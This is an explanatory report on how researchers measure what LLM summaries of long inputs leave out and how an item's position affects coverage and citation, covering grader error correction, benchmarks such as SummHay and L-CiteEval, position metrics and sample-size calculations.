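When the check is near the end of the log, the scorer credits 72 of the 80 summaries that mention the event and 4 of the 20 that don't, for a total of 76. When the check is in the middle, it credits 54 of 60 and 8 of 40, for a total of 62. The measured difference is 14 points, nearly a third less than the true difference of 20.

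*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the measured difference equals the real difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In the example, that is 20 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 14. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

The rule also affects the choice of a grader. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the harmless answers. The other caught 57% and passed 92%. The second was right more often overall (90% against 85%) because almost all the answers were harmless. But its J was 0.49 against 0.61, so it would shrink the measured difference between two models more. Overall accuracy can mislead testers in the same way when they plant events that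 most summaries mention, or that few do.

Testers can undo the shrinkage if they know the grader's error rates. In the example, they subtract the 20 points that the grader would award even if no summary mentioned the check, then divide by 0.7. This turns 76 back into 80 and 62 back into 60. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides software that makes such a correction and calculates how uncertain the result is. In the paper's example, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so a model that was always wrong would score 30 and a model that was always right would score 90.

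The correction requires a sample of summaries that people have marked, and it assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on marked and unmarked summaries. Suppose two models each mention the disabled check in 60 of 100 summaries, and the grader misses 10% of the mentions from both. If it also wrongly credits 20% of one model's omissions but only 10% of the other's, their scores are 62 and 58, and the four-point gap comes entirely from the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to measure the grader's error rates separately for each model they compare, or to justify using the same rates for both. It warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest error left after correction can make the worse one look better.

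### What the models of 2024 scored

Laban and colleagues tested the models in two setups. In one, the model received all 100 documents in a haystack. In the other, called retrieval, a separate program ranked the documents by relevance to the question and passed on only the top 15,000 tokens, about 16 documents. They tried several ranking programs, including Cohere's commercial product Rerank 3. For comparison, they added an ideal program that used the answer table to find the documents with the most relevant insights, which no real system could do.

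| Model | Coverage, all documents | Citation, all documents | Joint, all documents | Joint, Rerank 3 | Joint, ideal retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 28.9 |

When given all the documents, the models found many of the insights but cited them badly. GPT-4 Turbo covered more than half of the material, but only 14% of the documents it cited were correct, and it named less than 4% of the documents it should have. Retrieval greatly improved most models' citations because it left fewer wrong documents to cite, though Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better with all the documents. Retrieval also limits the score because some of the sources don't fit into 15,000 tokens. Even a summary with perfect citations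 for the documents it received would average only 84.

To estimate how well people do this task, Laban and colleagues paid two professional annotators to write ten summaries, five for conversations and five for news. The annotators read only the relevant documents from the ideal retrieval setup. They could search the text but not copy from it or use a language model, and they had up to two hours for each summary. Like the models, they knew how many insights to look for. Their joint score was 56.1, against 44.6 for the best model under the same conditions.

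This lead came from the annotators' citations, which scored 73.9, compared with 64.1 for the best model. Their coverage score of 74.5 was lower than those of Claude 3 Opus (81.4) and GPT-4o (76.6). The human scores are estimated from 10 of the 92 tasks, and Laban and colleagues present them as a reference point that people could probably beat with more time.

In one of the weakest setups in the study, a program picked the documents at random. Claude 3 Opus still reached a coverage score of 56.5, although it saw only about a sixth of the haystack. Much of this is because insights repeat across documents. An insight that appears in six of 100 documents has about a two-in-three chance of appearing at least once in a random 16. A model can therefore get a good coverage score in SummHay while ignoring most of its input. The joint score was much lower, at 11.1, because the model could not cite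 documents it had not seen. If an event occurs only once in a log, like the disabled check, a model that skips that part of the log will miss it.

### Citations without a planted answer

Testers know which sources are correct when they plant information in the input, but real documents come without an answer key, so researchers need another way to judge citations. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 11 tasks with inputs of roughly 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Three of the tasks were to summarize news, government reports and meetings. Each input was divided into numbered passages, and the models had to cite the passages that supported each statement. A smaller model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another then judged whether the cited passages supported the statement and whether any were irrelevant.

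A separate ROUGE-L score measured how much wording each summary shared, in the same order, with a reference summary. Eight models had similar ROUGE-L scores, between 19.2 and 23.0, but their citation scores ranged from 3.2 to 43.5. Qwen2-57B had the best ROUGE-L score and the worst citation score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best citation score, followed by GPT-4o with 41.6.

Asking for citations did not make the summaries worse. GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score was 19.0 without citations and 20.2 with them, and the scores of two smaller models rose by 2.5 and 3.1 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that looking for evidence adds a useful reasoning step.

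They also tested how well a model performs when it works from summaries instead of the original text, as an agent does after compaction. Llama 3.1 70B summarized each passage, which cut inputs from about 35,000 tokens to 7,000, and then answered questions from the summaries. On questions about a single document, its citation score rose from 25 to 61, but its answers contained 68% of the correct information, down from 77%. On questions that required facts from several documents, this share fell from 85% to 59%, and the citations got worse too. The summaries had probably dropped details needed to answer the questions.

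*L-CiteEval* can use real documents, and it accepts any passage that supports a statement, so citing a stray mention doesn't lower the score, whereas it would in SummHay. But a summary that omits the most important event can still get a perfect citation score in *L-CiteEval*, and scoring overlapping wording is a weak way to detect omissions. The citation scores also depend on how accurately a model judges whether the cited passages support the statements.

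### Newer models

The models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2024 are now several generations old, but partial results exist for models from 2025. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used SummHay questions with about 20 documents each and ran every question ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest joint score at 31.2, ahead of OpenAI's o3 (30.7), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (29.3) and GPT-4.1 (26.5). GPT-4o scored 23.9. These scores are not comparable with the 2024 scores, for which models received either the whole haystack or a different selection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97 on the programming tasks in the 2025 study, so the summaries were much harder for it.

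That study mainly tested what happens when users explain what they want bit by bit. When a simulated user revealed the request over several turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro's joint score fell to 24.9 and GPT-4o's fell to 10.6.

There appear to be no published SummHay scores for the leading models of 2026, so the closest evidence comes from related tests. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on precise retrieval, 12.2 on answering questions with citations and 15.1 on summarizing long documents. GPT-5.5 scored 92.4, 12.6 and 9.5. The tests use different measures, so their scores are not directly comparable with one another. Still, the results show that a model can score perfectly on retrieval while citation and summarization tests leave plenty of room to distinguish it from other models.

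*DRBench* is closer to SummHay in design, with 1,093 planted insights in 100 tasks. When the agents received all the company files directly, OpenAI's Deep Research, running on GPT-5, reported 42% of the insights, Google's Gemini 41% and the benchmark's own agent with GPT-5 39%. That last agent fell to 37% when it had to find the files through the company's apps. Each task also includes a public fact that the agent has to find on the web. None of the agents managed this, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall. *DRBench* notes that weaker models often report a number without the period or condition that gives it meaning, which the benchmark counts as a miss.

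Testers can also score summaries of real documents against a list of what a good summary should mention. *Gavel* (2026) does this for long legal cases with a checklist of 26 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its median score per item was only 0.43 out of 1. It scored very high on single-value facts, such as the filing date (0.97), and very low on the three groups of settlement details (0.12, 0.11 and 0.00). It reported too little far more often than too much, and the other models showed the same tendency.

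## Moving planted facts and measuring the effect of position

A coverage score is an average over the whole input, so a summarizer that always omits the middle can score the same as one whose omissions are spread evenly. Testers tell them apart by moving an item to different places in the input. They use the same item each time because a model may mention some items more often than others wherever they occur.

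### Ways to place an item

The simplest design puts the item at the start, middle or end of the input. *MathHay* (2024), a test of mathematical reasoning over long inputs, does this for questions that depend on one document. For questions that depend on two, it uses six arrangements, such as both documents in the middle, or one at the start and one at the end. Single-document questions were hardest when the document was in the middle. Two-document questions were hardest when one document was at the start and the other in the middle, so results for one item may not hold for several.

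Testing only three positions can also miss the stretch where a model does worst. GPT-4 Turbo had trouble with Greg Kamradt's sentence about the sandwich when it was between 10% and 50% of the way through, and a test at the start, middle and end would have covered only the edge of that range. Testing many positions avoids this but needs more runs. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tested needles at many positions in inputs to Hunyuan-A13B, a Chinese open model, while the model was still in training. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model did worst with needles between 30% and 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank as it trained on more long texts.

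When many documents contain relevant facts, as in SummHay, testers can sort the documents so that the relevant ones come first or last. Sorting moves all the relevant facts at once, but it also changes the distance between them.

Rotation handles several different items in one input. Testers make as many copies of the log as there are events and shift every event by one place from copy to copy:

| Copy of the log | Step 8 | Step 52 | Step 93 |
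|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing instruction | Disabled check | Failed backup |
| 2 | Failed backup | Billing instruction | Disabled check |
| 3 | Disabled check | Failed backup | Billing instruction |

Each column contains the same three events, so a difference in coverage between columns cannot come from the events themselves. Suppose each event has its own rate of being mentioned in a summary, and each position raises or lowers that rate by a fixed number of percentage points. The events' own rates have the same average in every column, so subtracting one column's average coverage from another's leaves only the effect of position.

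*BayesBench* (2026), which measures how models revise their beliefs during a conversation, proves that averaging each answer option over all positions cancels the position bias exactly. With five options, this takes five runs instead of the 120 needed to test every order.

The proof assumes that position adds or subtracts the same amount for every item. That can't hold for an event that nearly every summary mentions, because its coverage can hardly rise. Rotation also keeps the events in the same sequence. In the table, the disabled check comes directly after the billing instruction in two copies and never directly before it, so any influence of one event on the next would remain. Using all six orders would remove that influence. Each event also has to make sense at every step, which rules out, for example, an agent reporting a failed backup before starting one.

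### Measures of a position effect

Researchers usually boil the results down to one or two numbers. Laban and colleagues use sensitivity, the largest gap between the score in random order and the score with the relevant documents sorted to either end:

Sensitivity = the larger of |top − random| and |bottom − random|

Veseli and colleagues compare the ends with the middle. Their primacy intensity (PriMi) and recency intensity (ReCi) can be negative, but their lost-in-the-middle intensity (LiMi) can't:

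PriMi = first − middle

ReCi = last − middle

LiMi = PriMi + ReCi if both are above zero, and otherwise 0

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) adds two more measures, using models that summarized two or four videos at a time. For four videos, the middle-edge gap is the average coverage of the two middle videos minus the average of the two outer ones. Directional bias is the sum of the four coverage scores, weighted −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 from first to last, divided by their unweighted sum. A negative result means better coverage of early videos than of late ones.

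The following coverage figures are invented. Two summarizers receive logs with an event planted in the first, second, third or last quarter. The score for random order is the average of the scores for all four quarters, and the score for the middle is the average for the second and third.

| | Summarizer A | Summarizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, first quarter | 78 | 60 |
| Coverage, second quarter | 60 | 66 |
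| Coverage, third quarter | 64 | 72 |
| Coverage, last quarter | 74 | 78 |
| Random order | 69 | 69 |
| Middle | 62 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 9 | 9 |
| PriMi | 78 − 62 = 16 | 60 − 69 = −9 |
| ReCi | 74 − 62 = 12 | 78 − 69 = 9 |
| LiMi | 16 + 12 = 28 | 0 |
| Middle-edge gap | 62 − 76 = −14 | 69 − 69 = 0 |
| Directional bias | −1.0% | 7.2% |

The summarizers have the same average coverage and the same sensitivity, but A covers the middle poorly while B gets steadily better towards the end. Sensitivity can't distinguish them because it doesn't account for the middle or the direction of the gap. It also understates B's problem, since B's coverage rises by 18 points from the first quarter to the last. A's directional bias is close to zero because its strong start and strong end cancel out.

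LiMi adds two gaps, so A's score of 28 means that the middle is on average 14 points below the ends, which is the middle-edge gap. LiMi can also change abruptly. If A's coverage of the first quarter were 63, its LiMi would be 1 + 12 = 13, but if it were 61, LiMi would be 0, even though coverage of the end would still be 12 points higher than coverage of the middle.

Chance alone can also produce a positive LiMi. If position made no difference, the middle would still have the lowest of three noisy scores about a third of the time. LiMi counts those cases and never subtracts the opposite ones, so its average over many tests is above zero even when position has no effect. PriMi and ReCi don't have this problem.

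These measures don't show how good the summaries are. A summarizer that mentions 10% of the events at every position scores zero on every measure. Xu and colleagues note that a better model may show a larger position effect because it keeps more detail where it does well. Testers should therefore report the coverage at each position along with any single score.

### SummHay's position experiment

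Laban and colleagues ran their three best models on the full haystacks again after sorting the documents. For each question, they put all the relevant documents at the top or at the bottom. The table gives the joint scores, which combine coverage and citations:

| Model | Random order | Relevant documents at the top | At the bottom | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 13.8 | 24.1 | 12.6 |
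| Claude 3 Opus | 18.0 | 20.4 | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.9 | 47.1 | 38.9 | 9.2 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did best with the relevant documents at the bottom, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with them at the top. All three did worst with the documents in random order, although Gemini scored only one point lower than it did with the relevant documents at the bottom.

Laban and colleagues write that the experiment confirms the lost-in-the-middle effect. Lower scores in random order are consistent with that effect, since some of the relevant documents are then in the middle. But the researchers never put all the relevant documents in the middle, and sorting changes the spacing of the documents as well as their position. In the exam haystack, 19 of the 100 documents contain an insight about stress. Sorting puts all 19 side by side, while random order leaves an average of about four other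 documents between one and the next. A model may more easily notice that three neighboring documents recommend the same breathing exercise than connect three documents 30,000 tokens apart. Scores would then be lower in random order even if models used information in the middle as well as information anywhere else.

There is evidence that the spacing between relevant pieces of information matters. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested spacing separately from position, using inputs with ten relevant pieces. To test position, they divided each input into 16 segments and moved all ten pieces together from one segment to the next. To test spacing, they used 16 levels, from ten adjacent pieces to ten spread evenly over the whole input, and randomized the starting point so that position would not distort the comparison.

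The three commercial models and the larger open ones coped fairly well when the whole block moved, at least in the two tasks that mainly required finding information. They had more trouble when the pieces moved apart. In those two tasks, performance fell sharply with the first increases in distance and then more slowly. In a programming task, it varied by 20% to 30% between spacings. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters greatly reduced Qwen 2.5's weakness in the middle of the input, but even the largest models still struggled with scattered information. Tian and colleagues did not test summaries, but SummHay also requires models to combine scattered facts.

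The joint score also doesn't show whether position changed what the summaries mentioned or only what they cited. In random order, GPT-4o scored 66.1 for coverage and 16.2 for citation. If it had covered every insight with citations of the same quality, its joint score would have been about 16. Its joint score was 24.1 with the relevant documents at the bottom, so its citations must have improved. Claude 3 Opus's citations must have improved too, because its citation score was 22.3 in random order and its joint score reached 28.0. Coverage may or may not have changed for either model.

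A clearer version of the experiment would keep the relevant documents together in all conditions, put them at the top, middle or bottom, and report coverage and citations separately. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) did include a middle condition, using reordered documents from existing summarization datasets.

### How full the context window is

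An input of 100,000 tokens takes up 78% of a 128,000-token window but only 10% of a window of a million tokens. Veseli and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why some studies found a dip in the middle and others did not, so they measured relative length, the number of input tokens divided by the size of the model's window.

They tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling each window to seven levels from 6% to 100%. Each input contained one short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end, and other text filled the rest. There were four datasets of 100 cases, with two questions per case. For example, if the passage said that Julie was younger than Julian and Samantha was younger than Julie, the retrieval question was whether Julie was younger than Julian, which the passage states directly. The reasoning question was whether Samantha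 was younger than Julian, which a model has to infer.

Accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle when the input filled up to about half of the window. Averaged over models and datasets, LiMi peaked when the window was about 25% full for reasoning questions and 38% full for retrieval questions. In fuller windows the dip largely disappeared because accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. The models did not get better at using the middle. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage was at the end, worse when it was in the middle and worst at the beginning.

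Compaction typically happens when an agent's context window is nearly full. If summaries follow the same pattern, they are most likely to miss the earliest facts, such as the instruction at step 8 to leave the billing table alone.

The SummHay results also loosely fit the pattern. A haystack of 93,000 tokens filled almost three quarters of GPT-4o's 128,000-token window and just under half of Claude 3 Opus's 200,000-token window, and both models did best when the relevant documents came at the end. The same haystack filled less than a tenth of Gemini 1.5 Pro's window, and that model did best when they came at the beginning. But the three models differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish a link.

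Veseli and colleagues asked true-or-false questions. Unlike a request for a summary, such a question tells the model what to look for, as the needle test does, and a model that has missed the passage still has an even chance of guessing correctly. If a model finds the passage in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%. If it finds the passage in only 40%, its accuracy is 70%. Guessing therefore halves the gap from 20 points to 10. A summary that omits the disabled check scores nothing for it, so a position effect of the same strength would look larger in coverage scores.

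The researchers also separated finding a fact from using it. When models answered the retrieval question correctly, their accuracy on the matching reasoning question varied much less with the fact's position, and hardly at all for some models. When they answered the retrieval question incorrectly, their reasoning accuracy was noticeably lower for facts in the middle of the input. Position therefore seems to mainly affect whether a model finds a fact. To write a summary, a model also has to decide whether the fact is worth mentioning, which these experiments don't test.

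### Results from 2026

The most direct recent evidence on summaries comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested nine models on videos, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rotated the order of the videos so that each one appeared once in every position. The models wrote a few sentences about each video, and GPT-5.1 checked how many sentences of a human-written description the summary covered. For news videos, software measured the overlap in wording instead.

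No general pattern emerged. When GPT-5.4 summarized two short videos of household activities, its directional bias was −15%, meaning it covered the first video about a third more than the second. On the same kind of input, Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias was +18%, in favor of the second video. With four videos, both biases were about +2%. In all four-video tests, the middle-edge gap stayed within about two points of zero for GPT-5.4 and about one point for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several smaller models did worse on the middle videos even though their directional bias was close to zero. For example, InternVL3.5-14B had a directional bias of 0.07% and a middle-edge gap of −2.65 points on short leisure videos.

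The omissions in GPT-5.4's summaries were often details. One summary of a second video mentioned a pit stop or loose tires but not that people were changing tires. The prompt asked for a summary of every video, so no video could be left out entirely. The inputs were also short, with at most four videos of up to two minutes each. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

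Longer summaries did not fix the problem. In the longer household videos, the middle-edge gap grew from −2.3 points with two requested sentences per video to −4.2 with six. The researchers suggest that a tight length limit compresses everything and hides the unevenness. Telling models to pay equal attention to each video did not reliably help either. It evened out InternVL3.5-8B's scores on cooking videos, but partly by worsening coverage of the first and last videos.

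Position still makes a large difference to some recent models in question-answering tests. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* compared performance at the end and in the middle of the input at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens of solved mathematics problems as filler, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the test problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, the two scores differed by at most four points.

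Those three did less well when the filler was unsolved problems. With that filler, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and length. The researchers tried unrelated prose only on the five older models, and three of them stayed within four points at every length. In the older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. So position mattered most when the filler also contained problems to answer. In that case a model may simply have answered the wrong question, and the researchers say they can't fully separate this from an effect of position.

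Repeating the problem in the middle, much as SummHay repeats its insights, helped some models but not others. With two copies there, Kimi k2.5 improved from 40% to 92%, while Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%.

The effect of position can even reverse with the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The researchers attribute this to superficial clues such as shared words and simple connectors. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, found that changing which article came first had hardly any effect. The overlap in wording between the summaries and reference summaries typically changed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

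Software around the model can also create a position effect. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent whose running summary grew until it exceeded a word limit and lost its end. A customer's favorite skincare brand had moved to 93% of the way through the summary and was cut. Testers who see poor coverage of late events should check whether the model received and kept the whole text.

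### How many items a test needs

Suppose summaries mention an event in 80% of cases when it is at the end of the log and 70% when it is in the middle. A small test could easily miss this difference or find one in the wrong direction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. If each position has its own set of independent items, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance at the end + variance in the middle) ÷ gap²

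The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p × (1 − p), which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the end and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the middle. With a gap of 0.1, the test needs 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 items per position. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take almost 1,100 items per position. The *evalci* (2026) library does this kind of calculation.

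Grading errors further increase the number of items needed. With the example grader that shrinks differences by 30%, true rates of 80% and 70% would show up as 76% and 69%. Detecting this seven-point gap takes about 635 items per position.

Many position tests are much smaller. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* used 50 problems per condition, which gives a margin of error of up to about 14 points on each score. By the same formula, a test with 50 independent items per position can reliably detect a drop from 80% only if the drop is about 25 points or more. A sample of that size is enough to establish MiMo-v2-Flash's drop from 96% to 8%, but not a moderate effect.

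The formula assumes that the items are independent, but items in one haystack are not, because they share a topic, filler and often a summary. If a model writes a vague summary of one log, it may leave out all the events planted there. The events also compete for the same limited space.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the results within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, those 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

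For groups of equal size, the required number of items grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between items in the same group. Suppose testers plant three events in the middle of each log and three others at the end, and the correlation between events planted together is 0.3. The factor is 1.6, so they need about 465 events per position rather than 290, or 155 logs rather than 97. SummHay has about 620 insights, but they come from only ten haystacks, so correlation within haystacks could make the effective sample much smaller.

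Testers need fewer events if they place each one at every position. Some events are easier to miss than others, and this variation adds noise when each position has a separate set of events. When each event appears at both positions, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the results at the two positions vary together. With a correlation of 0.5 between positions, the variance falls from 0.37 to 0.19. Testers then need about 147 events instead of 290 at each position, and 294 summaries instead of 580.

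In such a test, the summaries would mention about 96 of the 147 events at both positions and 22 at neither. They would mention another 22 only when the event was at the end and 7 only when it was in the middle. The whole difference between positions comes from these 29 events. Testers have to calculate the uncertainty from the difference for each event, because treating the two sets of summaries as unrelated would make the margin of error too wide.

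Requesting several summaries of each log also reduces noise, because a model may mention the disabled check in one summary but not the next. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Testers should average the scores for each log's summaries and count the log once, because summaries of the same log are not independent. Miller advises against making a model's answers less varied just to reduce noise, since this changes the behavior being tested and can make scores vary more between questions.

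Testing many positions also raises the risk of false alarms. Fifteen positions give 105 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would look significant even if position had no effect. *evalci* can adjust for the number of comparisons, and *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* made such an adjustment in its main test of nine models at three lengths. Only 6 of the 27 differences between the end and the middle met its strict threshold, and MiMo-v2-Flash's 24-point drop at 32,000 tokens was not one of them. Testers lose less statistical power if they choose one comparison in advance, such as the middle third against the two ends, and use the rest of the data to describe how results vary with position.

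## Measuring position effects in real documents

Testers can plant events only in an input that they are free to write or alter. The manager from the migration example may want to know whether summaries of her company's real logs leave out some of the steps, and nobody has listed what those logs contain. In such cases, researchers match each sentence of a summary to the part of the source it came from, then look at which parts the summary used and which it skipped.

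### Tracing a summary back to its source

The simplest way to trace a summary back to its source is to look for the same words in both. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) did this with pairs of neighboring words. This method misses paraphrases, so "stopped checking records" in a summary would not match "validation disabled" in the log. Newer studies compare meanings. Some use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Others use a model trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement.

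The amount of text a summary devotes to each part of the input can be a misleading measure of how well it covers that part. In one of the video tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 67 words each about the first and third of four household videos, but it covered 43.9% of the reference description of the first and 40.5% of the third.

### Counting skipped sentences

Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, applied the comparison of meanings to 2,773 real and simulated conversations, 2,273 in English and 500 in French. The conversations ranged from Twitter exchanges averaging about 100 words to committee meetings of more than 10,000. GPT-4o and ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarized them.

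The method looks for source sentences that the summary skipped. It measures how similar each source sentence is to every summary sentence and turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the source sentence's score. A sentence counts as skipped if its score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for the conversation.

Two of these steps have side effects. Suppose a summary has three sentences. A source sentence with a similarity of 0.8 to each of them has a largest share of a third, the same as one with a similarity of 0.1 to each. A source sentence with similarities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 has a largest share of 0.45, so it counts as better represented than the one with 0.8 to each. The rescaling also puts roughly the same proportion of sentences below the threshold in every long conversation, about 16% if the standard distribution is bell-shaped and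 21% if it is flat. The method can therefore show where the least represented sentences are, but not how much a summary left out.

Sun and colleagues then calculate two scores from the positions of the skipped sentences. The leading score is high when the skipped sentences come late, because the summary must then have favored the beginning. The recency score is high when they come early. The larger score gives the direction of the bias, and its size is

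Magnitude = |leading score − recency score| × ln(e + number of tokens)

For example, if a summary skips only the last of ten sentences, the leading score is 1 and the recency score is 0.29. In a conversation of 667 tokens, the magnitude is 0.71 × 6.5 = 4.6.

When a summary skips several sentences, the formula gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its word count. A sentence five words longer than another counts about 150 times as much, so the result can depend almost entirely on the longest skipped sentence. The formula also divides by the number of skipped sentences, even though the weights already add up to 1. This makes the magnitude of the result shrink as conversations get longer, whatever the model does.

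### Checking the score against a known bias

To test the measure, Sun and colleagues made artificial summaries by copying 15%, 25% or 35% of a conversation's sentences from the beginning, the end or random places in the middle. The table shows results for the 15% extracts in English. It gives the magnitude, then the percentages of conversations that the method classified as leading and recency; the rest were neutral.

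| Summary | Short (about 670 tokens) | Medium (about 10,600) | Long (about 20,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the beginning | 1.48 (69.4 / 19.4) | 0.35 (70.4 / 29.6) | 0.14 (65.2 / 34.8) |
| Copied from the end | 1.46 (28.8 / 61.1) | 0.32 (44.5 / 55.5) | 0.16 (35.9 / 64.1) |
| Copied at random from the middle | 1.86 (50.0 / 42.8) | 0.26 (54.8 / 45.2) | 0.11 (46.2 / 53.8) |
| Written by the ten open models | 1.34–1.62 (37–47 / 23–32) | 0.06–0.08 (45–55 / 45–55) | 0.03 (47–55 / 45–53) |

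The method usually identified the direction correctly, more often for longer extracts. In short conversations, it classified 82% of extracts copied from the first 35% as favoring the beginning. But it misjudged many individual summaries, including more than a third of the extracts copied entirely from the first 15% of long conversations, which it classified as favoring the end. Real summaries are probably harder to judge because they paraphrase instead of copying sentences exactly.

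The magnitude did worse, since in short conversations it was highest for extracts from the middle, which favor neither end. An appendix reports a much smaller bias for these extracts (0.02, compared with 0.10 for extracts from the beginning), but that figure is the average leading score minus the average recency score, so opposite biases cancel out.

This matters for the main result, that position bias was strong in short conversations and almost disappeared in longer ones. Sun and colleagues themselves advise caution because a model that covers little of a long conversation may only look balanced. The extracts also give reason for doubt, because the magnitude for those from the beginning fell from 1.48 to 0.14 as conversations grew, although every one of them was as one-sided as before.

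The directions of the biases are more informative. In short English conversations, all ten open models favored the beginning more often than the end. GPT-4o favored the beginning in 61.2% of cases and the end in 29.2%. Summaries of the French conversations, which were calls to the Paris transport authority, slightly favored the end, perhaps because callers' problems get resolved there. *ThreadSumm* (2026), a study of online discussions, borrowed the method for finding skipped sentences but plotted their positions directly, which avoids the problems with the formula.

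### Whether the summary is accurate about each part

A summary can mention something from the middle of a document and get it wrong, so Wan and colleagues studied faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports the summary. They used models from 2023 and 2024 to summarize documents from six datasets, including news, scientific papers and SummHay. They then checked each summary sentence with MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement.

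Scoring the whole summary against each document would mix up faithfulness and coverage. If a summary has five sentences, each true of a different one of five documents, every document would score 20% because only one sentence in five is true of it. Wan and colleagues instead match each sentence to the document that supports it best and use only that score, which gives all five documents 100%.

With this method, faithfulness was usually highest for the first and last documents and lower in between. This U shape was clearest for collections of news articles and for scientific papers, whose sections the researchers treated as separate documents. Summaries of short scientific abstracts mostly favored the beginning. On SummHay's haystacks, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were less faithful to the middle. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle but less faithful on average.

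The method assigns a summary sentence that no document supports to the closest document, so the location of an invented statement is partly a guess. A document that the summary ignores gets no score, so skipping it doesn't lower the curve. A separate plot of coverage in an appendix shows either a U shape or a preference for the beginning.

### Putting the important documents elsewhere

To separate position from content, Wan and colleagues ranked documents by their similarity to a reference summary, placed the most similar ones at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and had GPT-4o summarize them again. The table gives the faithfulness scores:

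| Dataset | Original order | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific abstracts) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that summaries are generally most faithful when the documents are in their original order or the important ones are at the front. The top order was best on none of the datasets, and the middle order was best on both sets of papers. The researchers also report that the middle order changed scores most, by 4.3 points on average, but that average ignores whether scores rose or fell. With the signs kept, the average change was −3.0 for the middle, −2.8 for the top and +1.8 for the bottom.

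The clearest effect is a 21.9-point gap between the top and the bottom on SummHay, which had by far the longest inputs. Wan and colleagues suggest that models start to favour the end when inputs are very long. This fits the SummHay position experiment, in which GPT-4o's joint score was also highest when the relevant documents were at the bottom.

### Graders that depend on the order too

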